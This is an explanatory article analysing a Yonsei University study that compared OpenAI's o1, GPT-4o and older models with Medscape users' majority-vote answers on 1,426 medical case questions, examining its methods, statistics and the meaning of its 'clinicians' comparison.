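# The Yonsei study comparing OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o with clinicians on Medscape cases

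## What was tested, and on what kind of case?

In a test at Yonsei University College of Medicine in South Korea, OpenAI's o1 model correctly answered 94.3% of 1,426 multiple-choice questions about patient cases on the medical website Medscape. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, correctly answered 88.4%, and the answer Medscape users picked most often was correct for 85.0% of the questions.

Jaewon Jung, Hyunjae Kim, SungA Bae and Jin Young Park ran the test. Jung and Kim collected and analyzed the data. Bae works in the cardiology division and Park in the psychiatry department at Yongin Severance Hospital, part of Yonsei University. They posted the study in June 2025 on medRxiv, a server for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The final version, *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), came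 out in the journal *Medicine* (volume 105, issue 4) on 23 January 2026 and reports the same scores as the preprint.

In the preprint's abstract, Jung and colleagues compared the models with "clinicians" and wrote that the models could assist professionals "in clinical settings". In the journal's abstract, they changed these phrases to "Medscape respondents (majority vote)" and "in structured scenarios", though they kept "clinicians" in the title. Both changes are improvements, since nobody checked who the respondents were and multiple-choice cases are very different from clinical practice.

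### The Medscape format

A Medscape case challenge is an online teaching case for health professionals. It describes a patient over several web pages, often with photographs or scans, and at certain points the reader has to pick an answer from a short list. The reader then sees the correct option with an explanation, and how Medscape's users voted, according to Hadi, Tran and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians*.

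The Yonsei study used those votes to represent clinicians' performance and did not test any doctors itself. For each question, Jung and colleagues counted the option with the most votes as the clinicians' answer, whether it had received 90% of the votes or 35%.

Medscape asks contributors for cases of real patients, with good images where there are any. Each case should include a discussion of how the doctors reached the diagnosis, which other conditions could explain the findings, how to treat the disease and what happened to the patient. The condition can be a common one, such as an inflamed gallbladder, a rarer one that a doctor must not miss, a disease of a particular region, or just something interesting. A medical editor may ask for changes before publication.

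According to Jung and colleagues, the case author also sets the correct answer to each question, based on the confirmed diagnosis and clinical guidelines. Medscape's instructions to contributors don't cover multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much of the answer options contributors write and how much editors do. Either way, "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the case author. That standard is solid where a laboratory test has confirmed the disease, but less so where the question is which treatment or examination is "most appropriate", because competent doctors can differ on that.

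A case from November 2014 shows the format. A 45-year-old woman in Pakistan comes to an emergency department after two days of bleeding gums and bruises on both forearms. For the ten days before that, she had a high fever with shivering and severe pain in both legs. She takes no regular medicines and has not travelled.

The second page adds the examination and laboratory results. Her temperature, pulse and blood pressure are normal. She has pinpoint bleeding spots on her arms and legs (a photograph goes with this part), bleeding over the whites of both eyes, and bruises on her soft palate. She has 11 billion platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, per litre of blood, compared with at least about 150 billion in a healthy person. Her haemoglobin and white cells are also low. Her clotting tests are normal and her blood cultures grow nothing.

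The reader then chooses the most likely diagnosis from five options: leptospirosis, meningococcaemia, falciparum malaria, typhoid fever and dengue haemorrhagic fever. A printed hint points to the bruises, the bleeding in the eyes and the low blood counts in a patient who has a rash and whose fever has passed. The next page opens with the answer, dengue haemorrhagic fever, which is a dangerous complication of a mosquito-borne viral infection. A pair of antibody tests confirmed the diagnosis.

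The next pages of the case cover the spread of dengue, its risk factors and its treatment, and two more questions follow. One is what would put a different patient, a 30-year-old man with suspected dengue haemorrhagic fever, at greatest risk of that condition. The answer is a second dengue infection with a different type of the virus. The other is how to treat the woman, and the answer is supportive care: fluids, medicine for the fever, and blood products if she needs them. Both answers appear earlier in the case, where page four gives previous infection with one type of the virus as the major risk factor and page five describes the treatment as essentially supportive.

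The series leans toward unusual conditions, though not all of the material is this exotic. The editor's note at the top of the dengue case describes the series as covering conditions that are difficult to diagnose and that most clinicians seldom see. Of the 1,426 questions in the Yonsei set, 766 fall under internal medicine, which the researchers define to include infectious diseases, cardiology and cancer, and only 75 fall under psychiatry.

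### The four models

The researchers gave the questions to four large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo received only the written part of each case. GPT-4o and o1 are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, and they also received the pictures.

Of the four models, only o1 is a reasoning model. An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to produce a chain of intermediate steps first. With the woman from Pakistan, o1 could use those steps to compare each of the five diseases with the blood counts and drop an early favourite that doesn't fit. The prompt did not ask the other three models for such steps, and the study did not test GPT-4o with an instruction to think step by step. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is therefore partly a gap between answering more or less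 at once and answering after deliberation.

All four models are old by December 2026. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of the models it is retiring.

| Model | Version date in the study | Input | Temperature | OpenAI's shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Text | 0.1 | 23 October 2026 (last general version) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 | Text | 0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
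| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Text and images | 0.1 | 23 October 2026 |
| o1 | September 2024 | Text and images | 1.0 | 23 October 2026 |

Nobody can now repeat the Yonsei test with the same models through OpenAI's standard service, though anyone could run newer models on the same questions. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI still offered two later versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, but had announced that it would retire both on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

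Jung and colleagues date their o1 to September 2024 (bottom row of the table), but the model OpenAI released that month was o1-preview, an early version that it withdrew in July 2025. OpenAI's list dates the full o1 to 17 December 2024. Since o1-preview did not accept images and the researchers report giving images to o1, they more likely used the December version and recorded the date of the first announcement. The difference matters when comparing the result with other studies of "o1", some of which used the preview.

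### How the researchers ran the test

Jung and colleagues wrote a Python script that copied the cases from the public part of Medscape's case challenge section, without bypassing any login. The cases run from May 2011 to June 2024. The researchers removed each case's title, web address, publication date and authors' names to make it harder for a model to recognise a case from its training data. This was a concern because most of the cases were online before October 2023, when the training data of o1 and GPT-4o is said to end.

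They then sent the questions to the models through OpenAI's API. Every prompt began with instructions to act as "a specialist clinician", to bear in mind that the data concerned one patient who might have a rare disease, and to base the decision on the data and preferably on journals and textbooks. The instructions ended with "Examination findings are very important!" The rest of the prompt contained the question, the options, the text of the case and, for GPT-4o and o1, the images. The researchers did not alter the images Medscape's authors had uploaded, and they put any captions into the text.

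The remark about rare diseases is a useful tip, given the kind of case Medscape tends to publish, but it does little to favour the models, because the editor's note on the dengue case gives human readers much the same tip. The hint isn't an obvious source of unfairness either. In the dengue case it is part of the question, so a model that received the question as printed also received the hint.

The researchers asked each question in a new session, so the models could not carry over anything from earlier questions, even within the same case. The models could not browse the web or use other tools, and they had to return one of the listed options in a fixed format. The researchers did not set up automatic retries for failed requests.

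The remaining setting is the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, then draws one. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model choosing between two options gives A 60% and B 40%. A temperature of 1.0 leaves those probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.1 raises each to the tenth power, which gives A about 98% after rescaling. The three GPT models ran at 0.1, so they almost always gave their most likely answer.

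o1 ran at its default of 1.0, and Jung and colleagues put this down to the way the model is built. They list the mismatch among the study's limitations. It is hard to see how it could have produced o1's lead, since extra randomness at the moment of answering would more often spoil a right answer than rescue a wrong one. But it does mean that any single run of o1 contains some luck. The researchers repeated the whole set five times with both GPT-4o and o1 to see how far the answers moved.

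### 1,426 cases or 1,426 questions?

Jung and colleagues describe their material as 1,426 questions in some places and 1,426 cases in others. Both can't be right if the dengue case is at all typical, because it has three questions and only one patient (plus a hypothetical second patient). They evidently knew that a case could have several questions, since they chose a statistical method that allows for "nested questions within the same case".

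The number of patients can only be estimated. At three questions per case, the 1,426 questions would come from about 475 cases. The breakdown by question type suggests a similar number. There are 530 questions about diagnosis, 401 about the characteristics of a disease, 305 about treatment and 190 about examinations. If a case normally has one diagnosis question, there would be around 500 cases, though some may have none and others two.

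This matters for the statistics because questions about the same patient are not independent. A model that mistakes dengue for malaria may well then choose the wrong treatment. To compare models with respondents, Jung and colleagues reasonably dealt with this by using a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each case its own baseline level of difficulty. But the 95% confidence intervals beside the scores (the range of values compatible with the data at that level) appear to treat the answers as independent. The interval for o1 is 93.1% to 95.5%, which is exactly what the formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives for n = 1,426 independent answers.

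The intervals are probably slightly too narrow. With m questions per case and a correlation of r between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If there were three questions per case and a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative value, since the true one is unknown), the factor would be 1.4 and the interval would be about 18% wider. o1's range would then be roughly 92.9% to 95.7%, still far above the respondents' 85.0%. Confusing questions with cases does more harm in the description of the study, because "1,426 cases" sounds like 1,426 patients and there may have been a third as many.

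### What text went with a follow-up question?

A more awkward gap is that it is unclear how much of the case text the models were given for a question like the one about the woman's treatment. The prompt template has a slot for "All textual information", which Jung and colleagues do not define in the main text. For the first question of the dengue case, it presumably means pages one and two. For the treatment question, it could mean those same two pages or everything up to page five, which includes the diagnosis and the treatment.

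If the models received the whole case, some of the 896 questions that do not ask for a diagnosis were closer to reading comprehension than to medicine. The comparison with the respondents would still be fair in a sense, because they had seen the same pages, but o1's 97.0% on disease characteristics would be much less interesting. If the models received only the opening pages, they had less information than the respondents, and o1's lead on these questions if anything understates its advantage. Even then, some questions would have revealed the diagnosis. The one about the woman's treatment begins with the statement that tests have confirmed dengue haemorrhagic fever.

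GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four models, scored 56.4% on diagnosis and 62.0% on treatment. It could hardly have scored so low on diagnosis if those prompts had included the page with the answer. If the treatment prompts had included the discussion pages, its treatment score would probably have been higher, since even a weak model can often find a sentence about treatment and match it to an option. This suggests that the treatment prompts used the shorter text, without the discussion pages. The evidence is far from decisive, because a discussion page need not answer every follow-up question, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may have missed the relevant sentence in a long prompt. One complete prompt for a follow-up question, exactly as the researchers sent it, would show which text they used.

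## How well did each model do?

Unlike GPT-4o and o1, the two older models were correct less often than the majority answer. The counts below come from Jung and colleagues, except for the last column, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Who answered | Right, of 1,426 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 329 | 23.1% | | about 1,097 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 864 | 60.6% | 58.1–63.1% | 562 |
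| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,170 | 82.1% | 80.1–84.0% | 256 |
| Majority answer | 1,212 | 85.0% | 83.1–86.8% | 214 |
| GPT-4o | 1,261 | 88.4% | 86.8–90.1% | 165 |
| o1 | 1,345 | 94.3% | 93.1–95.5% | 81 |

Guessing at random would score 23.1%, because 906 of the questions had four options and 480 had five. The other 40 had from two to nine.

The last column is more useful because large differences look small when scores are close to 100%. o1 made 62% fewer errors than the majority answer, although their scores of 94.3% and 85.0% look fairly close. GPT-4o made 23% fewer errors than the majority answer, and o1 made about half as many as GPT-4o.

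Some of o1's 81 errors may be faults in the answer key, as has happened on another benchmark. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, in which Krohn-Grimberghe found more than twenty errors in the benchmark's calculators. A newer OpenAI model reached 95–97% on that test once it had the calculator's specification, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributed its remaining errors to the answer key. Nobody has similarly audited the Medscape questions, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfect doctor would score.

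### Results by question type and specialty

Jung and colleagues sorted the questions both by what they ask and by medical specialty, so each question is counted twice in this table, once in the top four rows and once in the bottom five.

| Group | Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Majority answer | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 530 | 56.4% | 76.8% | 78.1% | 84.9% | 92.6% |
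| Disease characteristics | 401 | 62.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Examination | 190 | 65.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 305 | 62.0% | 83.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 94.8% |
| Internal medicine | 766 | 59.0% | 80.2% | 83.3% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Major surgery | 87 | 64.4% | 79.3% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Pediatrics | 108 | 61.1% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Psychiatry | 75 | 60.0% | 82.7% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 97.3% |
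| Minor specialties | 390 | 62.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% |

o1's lead is widest on diagnosis, at 14.5 percentage points. Overall, o1 got 133 more questions right than the majority answer did. Of those, 77 are diagnosis questions, 29 are about disease characteristics, 14 about examinations and 13 about treatment. So diagnosis, with a bit more than a third of the questions, accounts for well over half of the lead.

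o1 made 66% fewer errors than the majority answer on diagnosis questions and 71% fewer on disease characteristics, so diagnosis isn't necessarily its special strength. Diagnosis left more room for improvement, because the majority answer was wrong on 116 of those questions and on only 41 about disease characteristics. o1's advantage was smaller on examinations (50% fewer errors) and treatment (45%).

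GPT-4o got 274 of the 305 treatment questions right and the majority answer got 276, a difference well within chance (P = .715). GPT-4 Turbo trailed the majority answer by 42 questions overall, 23 of them about treatment and only 7 about diagnosis. Outdated answers can't explain much of GPT-4o's result. The cases go back to 2011, so a model trained on newer guidelines might pick a treatment that the case author would not have accepted at the time, but o1 should have had the same problem and it got 289 right.

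The specialty labels are broad. "Major surgery" includes obstetrics and gynecology, and "minor specialties" covers fields as different as dermatology, emergency medicine and neurosurgery.

o1 led in every specialty except pediatrics, where it got 99 of 108 questions right and the majority answer got 100. The unusual score here is the majority's. At its overall rate, o1 would have got about 102 pediatric questions right, so 99 is nothing remarkable. The majority answer would have got about 92 and got 100, its best result in any specialty. Perhaps the pediatric questions were easier for people, or perhaps pediatricians made up more of the voters. With 108 questions it could also be luck.

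### What an odds ratio of 3.20 means

These comparisons use a mixed-effects logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The majority answer was right 1,212 times and wrong 214 times, so its odds were 5.7 to 1. The odds for o1 were 16.6 to 1.

The regression describes each answer with a sum:

log(odds of a right answer) = baseline + effect of who is answering + effect of the case

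The regression is called "mixed-effects" because it adds together two kinds of effect. The effect of who is answering is "fixed", meaning that the regression estimates a separate number for each answerer, such as o1 or GPT-4o. The effect of the case is "random", meaning that the regression treats each case's difficulty as a draw from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates how wide that curve is.

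Medical statisticians use the same method for patients grouped in hospitals. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery* (Sanagou, Wolfe and colleagues, 2012) applied it to 32,354 heart operations in 18 Australian hospitals. Ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the grouping, gave confidence intervals for the effects of hospital characteristics that were too narrow.

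The regression gives an odds ratio of 3.20 for o1 against the majority answer (95% confidence interval 2.42 to 4.23) and 1.39 for GPT-4o (1.10 to 1.74). o1 was 1.11 times as likely as the majority answer to be right (94.3% divided by 85.0%), not 3.2 times as likely. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns, odds ratios always look more dramatic than ratios of probabilities.

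If the majority answer to a case has an 85% chance of being right, its odds are 5.67. Multiplying those by the odds ratio of 3.20 gives 18.1, or a 94.8% chance that o1 is right. On a harder case, where the majority has a 50% chance, the odds rise from 1 to 3.20 and o1's chance is 76%. The regression assumes that the same multiplier applies to easy and hard cases, which may or may not be true.

Dividing 16.6 by 5.7 gives 2.93, not 3.20. This isn't an error, because an odds ratio within groups tends to be further from 1 than the odds ratio for everybody pooled, as Sanagou and colleagues explain. Suppose the majority gets 95% of the easy cases right and 50% of the hard ones, and each kind makes up half the total. A model with four times the odds on every case would get 98.7% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Averaged over both halves, that is 72.5% for the majority and 89.4% for the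 model, and the odds ratio between those averages is 3.2, even though it is 4 on every case.

The difference between the reported odds ratio and the one from the plain counts is small for the whole set of questions (3.20 against 2.93) but large in some subgroups. For disease characteristics, Jung and colleagues report an odds ratio of 18.14 for o1, with an interval of 5.65 to 58.24, although the plain counts (389 right against 360) give 3.7. All four odds ratios by question type, from 4.39 to 18.14, are higher than the overall 3.20, which would be impossible if the overall figure were any kind of average of them. In psychiatry and pediatrics, the reported odds ratios match the plain counts exactly, as happens when the method finds no differences in difficulty between cases.

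The subgroup odds ratios can't be compared with each other, because the scale of each one depends on how much the cases in that group seem to vary. The percentages or the error counts are a better way to see where o1's lead is largest.

### Eighteen tests without a correction

Jung and colleagues called a result statistically significant if its P value was below .05. Of the 18 comparisons with the majority answer, one for each of the two models in each of nine subgroups, 11 met that standard. The paper described no correction for the number of tests.

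At a threshold of .05, a test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Even if neither model had any real advantage, 18 tests would produce about one "significant" result on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (*Etymologia*, 2015). Here that gives .05/18, or about .0028.

Six results meet the significance threshold. Five are o1's results on diagnosis, disease characteristics, examination, internal medicine and the minor specialties, and the sixth is GPT-4o's result on diagnosis (P = .002). o1's leads in treatment (P = .005), surgery (P = .030) and psychiatry (P = .030) don't meet it.

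Bonferroni is a strict rule, and *Etymologia* notes the criticism that it makes researchers miss real differences. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the P values from smallest to largest and allows the second twice the Bonferroni threshold, the third three times, and so on. With that method, o1's lead on treatment is significant, as is GPT-4o's lead in the minor specialties. Surgery and psychiatry still narrowly miss significance, because the tenth-smallest P value is .030 and would need to be .028 or lower.

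o1 led the majority answer by about 9 percentage points in surgery and 11 in psychiatry, much the same as its overall lead. It could still be better in both, but the groups (87 questions in surgery and 75 in psychiatry) are too small to show this convincingly on their own. The correction does count against singling out psychiatry as an area where o1 is unusually good, since its 97.3% there comes from 73 right answers, compared with the majority's 65.

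### Five runs of the same questions

For the repeat runs, Jung and colleagues report how often each model was right every time and how often it was right at least once (90.3% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for o1). The middle two rows of this table follow from those figures.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all five runs | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| Right in some runs, wrong in others | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Wrong in all five runs | 9.7% | 4.4% |
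| Reported agreement coefficient | 0.760 | 0.881 |

A lucky run can't explain o1's lead over GPT-4o. o1 got the same 90.7% of questions right every time, so none of its runs can have scored below that, and no run of GPT-4o can have scored above 90.3%. Even GPT-4o's worst possible run (86.2%) beats the majority answer.

Each model's answers flipped between right and wrong from run to run on about 4 to 5% of questions, or roughly 58 for GPT-4o and 70 for o1. That is a small number, but a user who asks once can't tell whether their question is one of them. The count excludes questions where a model switched from one wrong option to another. o1's consistent errors are a bigger problem, because it missed about 63 questions in every run and asking again would not have helped with those.

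Older models were much less consistent. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took a 335-question exam five times. Its score stayed between 60% and 62%, but it changed its answers to between 21% and 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next.

The agreement coefficients are harder to interpret, because o1 had the higher one even though it changed its answer between runs on slightly more questions than GPT-4o did. The coefficients are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in the answers comes from differences between questions or cases rather than between runs. Jung and colleagues call GPT-4o's 0.760 "substantial" and o1's 0.881 "almost perfect", and conclude that o1 was more consistent.

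Agreement beyond chance, a simpler measure, gives a rough check. Two of the five runs, picked at random, will disagree 40% of the time on a question the model got right four times out of five, and 60% of the time on one it got right three times. Two runs of GPT-4o therefore disagree on about 1.6 to 2.5% of all questions. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 88.4% correct, would disagree on 20.5%, so GPT-4o's agreement beyond chance is around 0.9. Two runs of o1 disagree on 2.0 to 2.9% of questions, but unrelated sets that are each 94.3% correct would disagree on only 10.8%, so its agreement beyond chance is about 0.8.

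This reverses the order of the published coefficients. The two measures differ, and Sanagou and colleagues caution that the intraclass correlation has no exact equivalent in logistic regression and depends on how common the outcome is. The regression may also have grouped the answers by case instead of by question, or the two numbers may have been mixed up. The labels matter little in any case, because *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists two rival scales for the intraclass correlation, one that rates both 0.760 and 0.881 as "good" and another that rates both as "excellent". The flip rates are a better guide, and they suggest that the two models were about equally steady.

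### Results on other medical questions

Hadi and colleagues had earlier tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 150 image-free Medscape cases from September 2021 to January 2023. It got 74 right, or 49%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the Yonsei study's diagnosis questions, at 56.4%, but the earlier result has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the two are compatible.

Hadi and colleagues also report an "overall accuracy" of 74%, which is misleading. They treated each of the four options in a case as a separate judgment, so a wrong answer still earned credit for the two wrong options ChatGPT had not picked. Someone who got every case wrong would score 50% on this measure, and someone guessing at random would score 62.5%. The number to compare with the Yonsei results is 49%.

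Jung and colleagues contrast that result with their own and credit the improvement to models that accept images, but in their results most of the progress since GPT-3.5 came from better handling of text. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw no images, got 306 more questions right than GPT-3.5 Turbo, while o1 got only 175 more right than GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4o and o1 have reached similar scores on medical exams. *Performance of GPT-4o and o1-Pro on United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment-style items* (Vakili, Ahmad and Zolfaghari, 2025) used 374 text questions from a commercial question bank, modeled on the exam British medical students must pass to graduate. GPT-4o scored 88.8%, and o1-pro, a version of o1 that spends more computation on each answer, scored 93.0%. The pass mark was 57.5%.

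*GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty Access Examination* (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 176 text questions from Spain's national exam for specialist training. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly and o1 92.6%. A panel of specialists who teach at an exam-preparation company got 94.3%, but they could look things up and consult language models. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few questions.

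GPT-4o scored between 88% and 90% on three quite different sets of questions, and o1 or o1-pro scored between 92% and 95%. The models' high scores are therefore not specific to Medscape. The similar scores also suggest that Medscape's "challenging" cases were no harder for the models than exam questions are.

Scores at this level also leave little room for newer models to stand out. On MedQA, a widely used set of US licensing exam-style questions, GPT-5 scored 95.84%, about 5 points above GPT-4o, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). The best model in *From Small to Large* (2026), from November, scored 94.7%. The same paper shows that this ceiling is specific to the licensing-exam questions, because the best model still trails human experts on MedMCQA, another multiple-choice medical test. On the Medscape set, a new model could beat o1 by at most 81 questions,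 and by fewer if the answer key contains errors.

### Which questions did o1 miss?

o1's lead of 133 questions is a net figure. It combines the questions that o1 got right and the majority got wrong with those where it was the other way round, and Jung and colleagues do not report the two separately.

The totals give only a range for how many questions o1 got right and the majority answer got wrong, and the reverse. If the majority answer was also wrong on all 81 questions that o1 missed, then o1 was right on 133 questions that the majority missed, and the majority was right on none that o1 missed. If the majority answer was right on all 81, those numbers become 214 and 81. The majority answer got one more pediatric question right than o1 did, so o1 must have missed at least one question that the majority got right, which narrows the range very slightly.

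Whatever the true number, o1's overall lead is real. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions, uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong, and measures how far they are from an even split. Even o1's least favorable split, 214 to 81, is far beyond chance, and any other possible split would make the result stronger. GPT-4o's lead of 49 is less secure, but its least favorable split, 214 to 165, would still give a P value of about .01.

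If o1's errors were unrelated to the majority's, the majority would have been right on about 69 of the 81. The true number is probably lower, because people and models tend to struggle with the same questions. In the Spanish exam, both models and the specialists got all 32 of the easiest questions right. On the 13 that the fewest candidates had answered correctly, GPT-4o got 8, o1 got 10 and the specialists got 9. Hadi and colleagues' Medscape data provide some evidence of this too. ChatGPT picked the same answer as most users in 92 cases but was right in only 74 overall, so it made the same mistake as they did in at least 18.

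Two models from the same company miss the same questions far more often than chance would predict. Vakili and colleagues report that o1-pro got 20 questions right that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o got 4 right that o1-pro missed. Both models got another 22 wrong, compared with the roughly 3 expected if their errors were unrelated. Asking GPT-4o to check o1 would therefore catch few of o1's mistakes.

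The Yonsei study doesn't report how often o1 was right on the questions where either o1 or the majority of clinicians was right, but not both. Whether people could catch o1's mistakes depends on that figure, which is somewhere between 73% and 99%. At 99%, a doctor who disagreed with o1 on a Medscape case would do best to defer to it nearly every time. At 73%, o1 would be wrong in more than a quarter of such disagreements, and it would be well worth having someone review them.

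## Who were the clinicians that o1 beat?

The 85.0% accuracy on the Medscape questions is that of the majority answer, not of any one doctor. For each question, Jung and colleagues took the option with the most votes. Different people voted on different questions, and nobody had to answer all 1,426.

Jung and colleagues knew very little about the people who voted. In their limitations, the researchers call them "site voters" and note that nobody verified their credentials. They add that people answered casually because a wrong answer had no academic or clinical consequences. The researchers don't report how many people voted on each question, so a majority answer could come from thousands of votes or from a few dozen.

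The article's wording only partly reflects this. The journal's abstract refers to Medscape respondents where the preprint referred to "clinicians". But the journal's discussion section still opens with the finding that the models can outperform clinicians, the conclusion repeats it, and the title also implies that o1 beat doctors.

### Who can vote on Medscape?

Medscape describes itself as a site for professionals, unlike its sister site WebMD, which is for consumers. Accounts are free. According to Medscape's *Creating an account*, people register by filling in a web form, setting a password and choosing newsletters, and the steps don't include a check of a medical licence. People also choose their own specialty, and Medscape advises anyone who can't find theirs to look under "other" or pick the closest one.

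Most voters probably work or study in health care, because few other people would read several pages of clinical detail. But they could be cardiologists, nurses, pharmacists or second-year medical students, and a cardiologist's vote on a skin disease counts as much as a dermatologist's.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that all this may have led them to underestimate real clinicians. Someone in a hurry may skip the laboratory results, and someone who only wants to read the explanation can click on any option. (There is a small bias the other way too, since respondents could look things up and the models couldn't.)

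But careless votes harm a majority answer much less than an individual's score. Suppose 100 careful doctors split 45, 30, 15 and 10 across four options, with the 45 on the right one. Then add 100 people who click at random, 25 on each option. The totals become 70, 55, 40 and 35. The share of voters who are right drops from 45% to 35%, but the right option still leads because the random votes add equally to every option.

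Unqualified voters change the majority answer when the crowd is so small that a few random clicks can decide the result, or when many of them share a misconception. For example, most people who know little about tropical medicine might see a high fever and choose malaria. Both situations must happen sometimes, so unqualified voters have probably lowered the 85.0% figure, though it is unclear by how much.

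### Why a crowd scores higher than its members

The same example contains a bias in the opposite direction, which Jung and colleagues don't discuss. Of the 100 careful doctors, 55 chose a wrong answer, yet the group counts as right. On a test made up of such questions, the average doctor would score 45%, while the most common answer would score 100%.

The size of a crowd affects how often its most popular answer is right. If each voter independently has a 45% chance of choosing the right option and 30%, 15% and 10% chances of choosing the others, a single voter is right 45% of the time. With 100 voters, the right option leads the runner-up by 15 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 votes, so it comes first about 95% of the time. With 1,000 voters it nearly always does, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows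 only with its square root.

Pooling answers doesn't help when the most popular option is wrong. If 45% of people tend to choose malaria and 30% choose dengue, the correct answer, a larger crowd is more likely to pick malaria. The pooled answer then scores 0%, while the average person would score 30%. Pooling therefore raises the total score only if it gains more on questions where the most popular option is right than it loses on the others. On Medscape, the most popular option was right on 1,212 of the 1,426 questions, so a net gain is likely.

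### How well could the average respondent have done?

A reader can put an upper limit on the average respondent's score without seeing any of the votes. For each question, let p be the share of voters who chose the right option. The average of p over all the questions is the average respondent's accuracy, or more exactly, the expected score if one voter is picked at random for each question.

Where the majority answer was right, p can be anything up to 1. Where it was wrong, some other option had at least as many votes as the right one, so p can't be more than one half. That gives:

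average accuracy ≤ (1,212 × 1 + 214 × ½) / 1,426 = 1,319 / 1,426 = 92.5%

o1 answered 1,345 questions correctly, or 94.3%. It therefore beat the average respondent on these questions, however the votes fell and whoever cast them.

The true figure must be well below the 92.5% ceiling. Reaching it would require every voter to be right on all 1,212 questions that the majority got right, and exactly half to be right on each of the other 214. If the right option took 75% of the votes when it won and 20% when it lost, which are invented but not outlandish shares, the average respondent would score 67%. Based on the votes alone, the average could be as low as about 20%, because with four or five options the right one can win with little more than a quarter or a fifth of the votes.

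GPT-4o very probably beat the average respondent, but the ceiling of 1,319 right answers doesn't guarantee it, because GPT-4o got only 1,261. Even if half the voters were right on each of the 214 questions that the majority got wrong, the average respondent would have to get more than 95% of the others right to overtake GPT-4o. If only a quarter were right on those 214, the average respondent would need 99.6% on the rest.

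The same calculation works for each type of question.

| Questions | Ceiling for the average respondent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 89.1% | 84.9% | 92.6% |
| Disease characteristics | 94.9% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Examination | 92.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 95.2% | 89.8% | 94.8% |
| All | 92.5% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

o1 is above the ceiling on diagnosis and disease characteristics, exactly level with it on examination, and just below it on treatment. Among the specialties, pediatrics is the only one where o1 falls short (91.7%, with a ceiling of 96.3%). Falling short doesn't mean that the average respondent did better than o1. It means that arithmetic can't rule it out.

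The ceiling applies only to the average. Some individuals, or specialists who voted only on cases in their own field, may have scored above 95%, but the published percentages don't separate them from everyone else. Neither o1's result nor GPT-4o's is evidence of how the model compares with verified specialists.

Jung and colleagues could have reported the average respondent's actual score. Medscape shows the share of users who chose each option, as Hadi and colleagues describe, so anyone recording the most popular answer to a question could also record the share who chose the correct one. The average of those shares across the 1,426 questions would be more informative than any ceiling, and would have been a useful second row in the results alongside the majority answer.

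### How Medscape users split their votes

A different study, *Language Models and a Second Opinion Use Case* (Noever, 2024), gives some vote shares. It collected 183 Medscape cases from January 2023 to October 2024, a period that overlaps with the last year and a half of the Yonsei set. Each case had two multiple-choice questions.

Noever measured disagreement with entropy, the sum of −p log p over the options, where p is now each option's share of the votes. Entropy is zero if everybody picks the same option and highest if the votes spread evenly. Noever counted a value below 0.4 as clear consensus. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but entropy falls below 0.4 only if the leading option gets at least about 86% of the votes with natural logarithms, or about 92% with base 2.

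Only 10.7% of the questions had a clear consensus. Another 13.7% were "very ambiguous", with an entropy above 1.2, and most of the rest were in between. The split of 45, 30, 15 and 10 has an entropy of 1.24 with natural logarithms (and more with base 2), so it counts as very ambiguous. On a more typical question, the gap between the crowd and its individual members would be smaller.

These figures suggest that GPT-4o did outperform the average respondent. It would have lost only if, where the majority was right, an average of more than 95% of voters had chosen the correct answer, and Noever's voters agreed much less than that.

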